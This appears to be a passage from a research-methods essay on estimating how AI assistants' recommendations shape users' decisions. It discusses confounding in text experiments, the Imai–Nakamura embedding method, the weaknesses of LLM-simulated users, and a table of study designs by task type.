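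However, only a quarter of the negative ads focus on policy, compared with two thirds of the other ads. Average turnout is 36% among people who saw a negative ad and 46.7% among the rest. This gap of 10.7 points exaggerates the effect of negativity by a third because it also reflects the difference in policy focus, even though the ads were assigned at random. Similarly, conversations in which an assistant recommends leaving may also contain more sympathy or more facts.

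The problem is common in survey experiments that use text. Fong and Grimmer reviewed 29 of these experiments, published in two leading political science journals from 2015 to 2019. In 66% of them, another feature of the text could have caused the result, and 97% used only one text per condition. They recommend using many versions of each text, and measuring and adjusting for other features that might matter. Their Hong Kong experiment drew on more than 500,000 possible combinations of arguments and wording.

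*How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2018; journal version 2022) extends the approach to several features. Its key assumption is that any feature the researchers leave out either doesn't affect readers' responses or is unrelated to the features they include. An analyst who measured recommendations and length but not sympathy would have to assume that sympathy doesn't affect responses, or that it is no more common when the assistant recommends leaving.

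*Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Imai and Nakamura, 2024) proposes a way to adjust for text features that nobody has listed. An open-weight language model writes each text or reproduces an existing one word for word, and the researchers save the model's internal representation of it, a long list of numbers. They then train another network to extract from those numbers what predicts readers' responses, apart from the feature being studied, and compare texts that differ in that feature but are otherwise similar. They applied the method to biographies of political candidates and found that military experience affected how voters rated them.

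The researchers must still name the feature of interest in advance and be able to change it without changing the rest of the text. A recommendation to take a sabbatical may meet that condition, but supportiveness probably does not, since making an assistant more supportive changes its tone, its questions and often its advice. Nakamura and Imai make a similar point about a text's ideological orientation, and suggest defining such a feature broadly enough to include everything that has to change with it.

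*The Confounder Trap* (2026) adds that a method of this kind works only if there is no interference and the treatment has no hidden versions. "You could take some time off" may be one treatment for an exhausted nurse and another for a nurse who fears dismissal. A label that records only whether the assistant suggested time off would not capture that difference.

Nakamura and Imai's method for sequences could in principle estimate whether an early recommendation has more effect than a late one. It assumes that the whole text is randomly assigned, so it does not cover a reader whose replies shape the conversation, but it could be used on conversations shown at random to other people. The texts would also have to vary enough in the feature being studied. In their analysis of the Hong Kong experiment, Nakamura and Imai left out people who had seen three-part texts, because all of those texts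 contained the argument of interest. Likewise, if an assistant recommends rest to every exhausted nurse, its conversations cannot show what would have happened without that recommendation.

### Simulated users

Using language models to simulate users might avoid these problems, though simulated users may not respond as people do. Researchers could run the same conversation twice with the same simulated nurse, changing one message, and compare the responses. They can't do this with a real nurse, who can have the conversation for the first time only once.

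In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 40 people complete shopping tasks with Amazon's assistant Rufus, then had a language model play each person and repeat the tasks. The simulated shoppers usually matched the people they imitated on whether to buy anything. But only about 2% of the pairs chose the same product, and the two shoppers in a pair soon took different steps through the task. A person who shopped twice would not always pick the same product either, so some of the mismatch is not the simulation's error, but the result is still poor for research on which product people choose.

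Simulated users also differ from real people in how they change their minds. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that none of the tested models reproduced participants' initial views. Some models changed their views much as people did, but only when the researchers supplied the participants' real starting points. Accuracy declined as the views moved further from a human starting point. This is a particular problem in long conversations, because each simulated reply becomes the starting point for the next.

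Purpose-built simulators can imitate changes in people's beliefs better than ordinary ones. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability* scored simulated users on how closely their beliefs moved like people's. Ordinary simulated users scored 64, a human reference scored 80, and a simulator that kept an explicit record of its beliefs as probabilities scored 81. But a simulator that imitates people well in known conversations may still respond wrongly to a new kind of assistant or a decision such as leaving a job.

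Small changes in the instructions given to simulated users can also matter. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) told simulated users to use polite phrases such as "please" and "thank you" only sparingly. The tested assistant's success rate fell only from 50.0% to 46.7%, but 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level. Some of that movement could be chance, but an experimenter trying to detect a shift of a few points cannot rely on simulated users whose politeness may change the results by a similar amount.

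Both the assistant and the simulated users in that test ran on GPT-4o. Newer models may imitate people better, but researchers would need data from people to find out. Until then, simulated users are most useful for rehearsals, such as checking whether an assistant keeps to its role before a nurse talks to it.

### What researchers can identify in each kind of task

The table is for researchers who control the assistant and can survey its users. The less they know about the options in advance, the more they are limited to measuring the total effect of an assistant or a message.

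| Task | Most suitable design | What it can identify | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing from a catalogue, such as a laptop | Randomise options within each user, with a check for competition between them | The effect of listing an option, the further effect of recommending it, and changes in beliefs about each option | How much of the further effect came from changed beliefs |
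| Advice among a few known options, such as two job offers | Randomise instructions between users and ask about every option before and after | The total effect on the choice and on beliefs about each option, and changes in trade-offs if users also make paired choices | How much of the effect came from reminding users of an option they already knew |
| Open personal advice, such as whether to leave a job | Randomise instructions between users, or randomise a single turn | The effect of the instructions or the message on plans, on the options users list, and on beliefs about broad courses of action | The effect of pure exposure, and so a clean split between exposure and information |
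| Long-term companionship | Assign users to different assistants, or to none, for months | The total effect on choices, stated beliefs and trade-offs, if few users drop out | Which conversations caused the change, and whether they did so through exposure, information or a preference shift |
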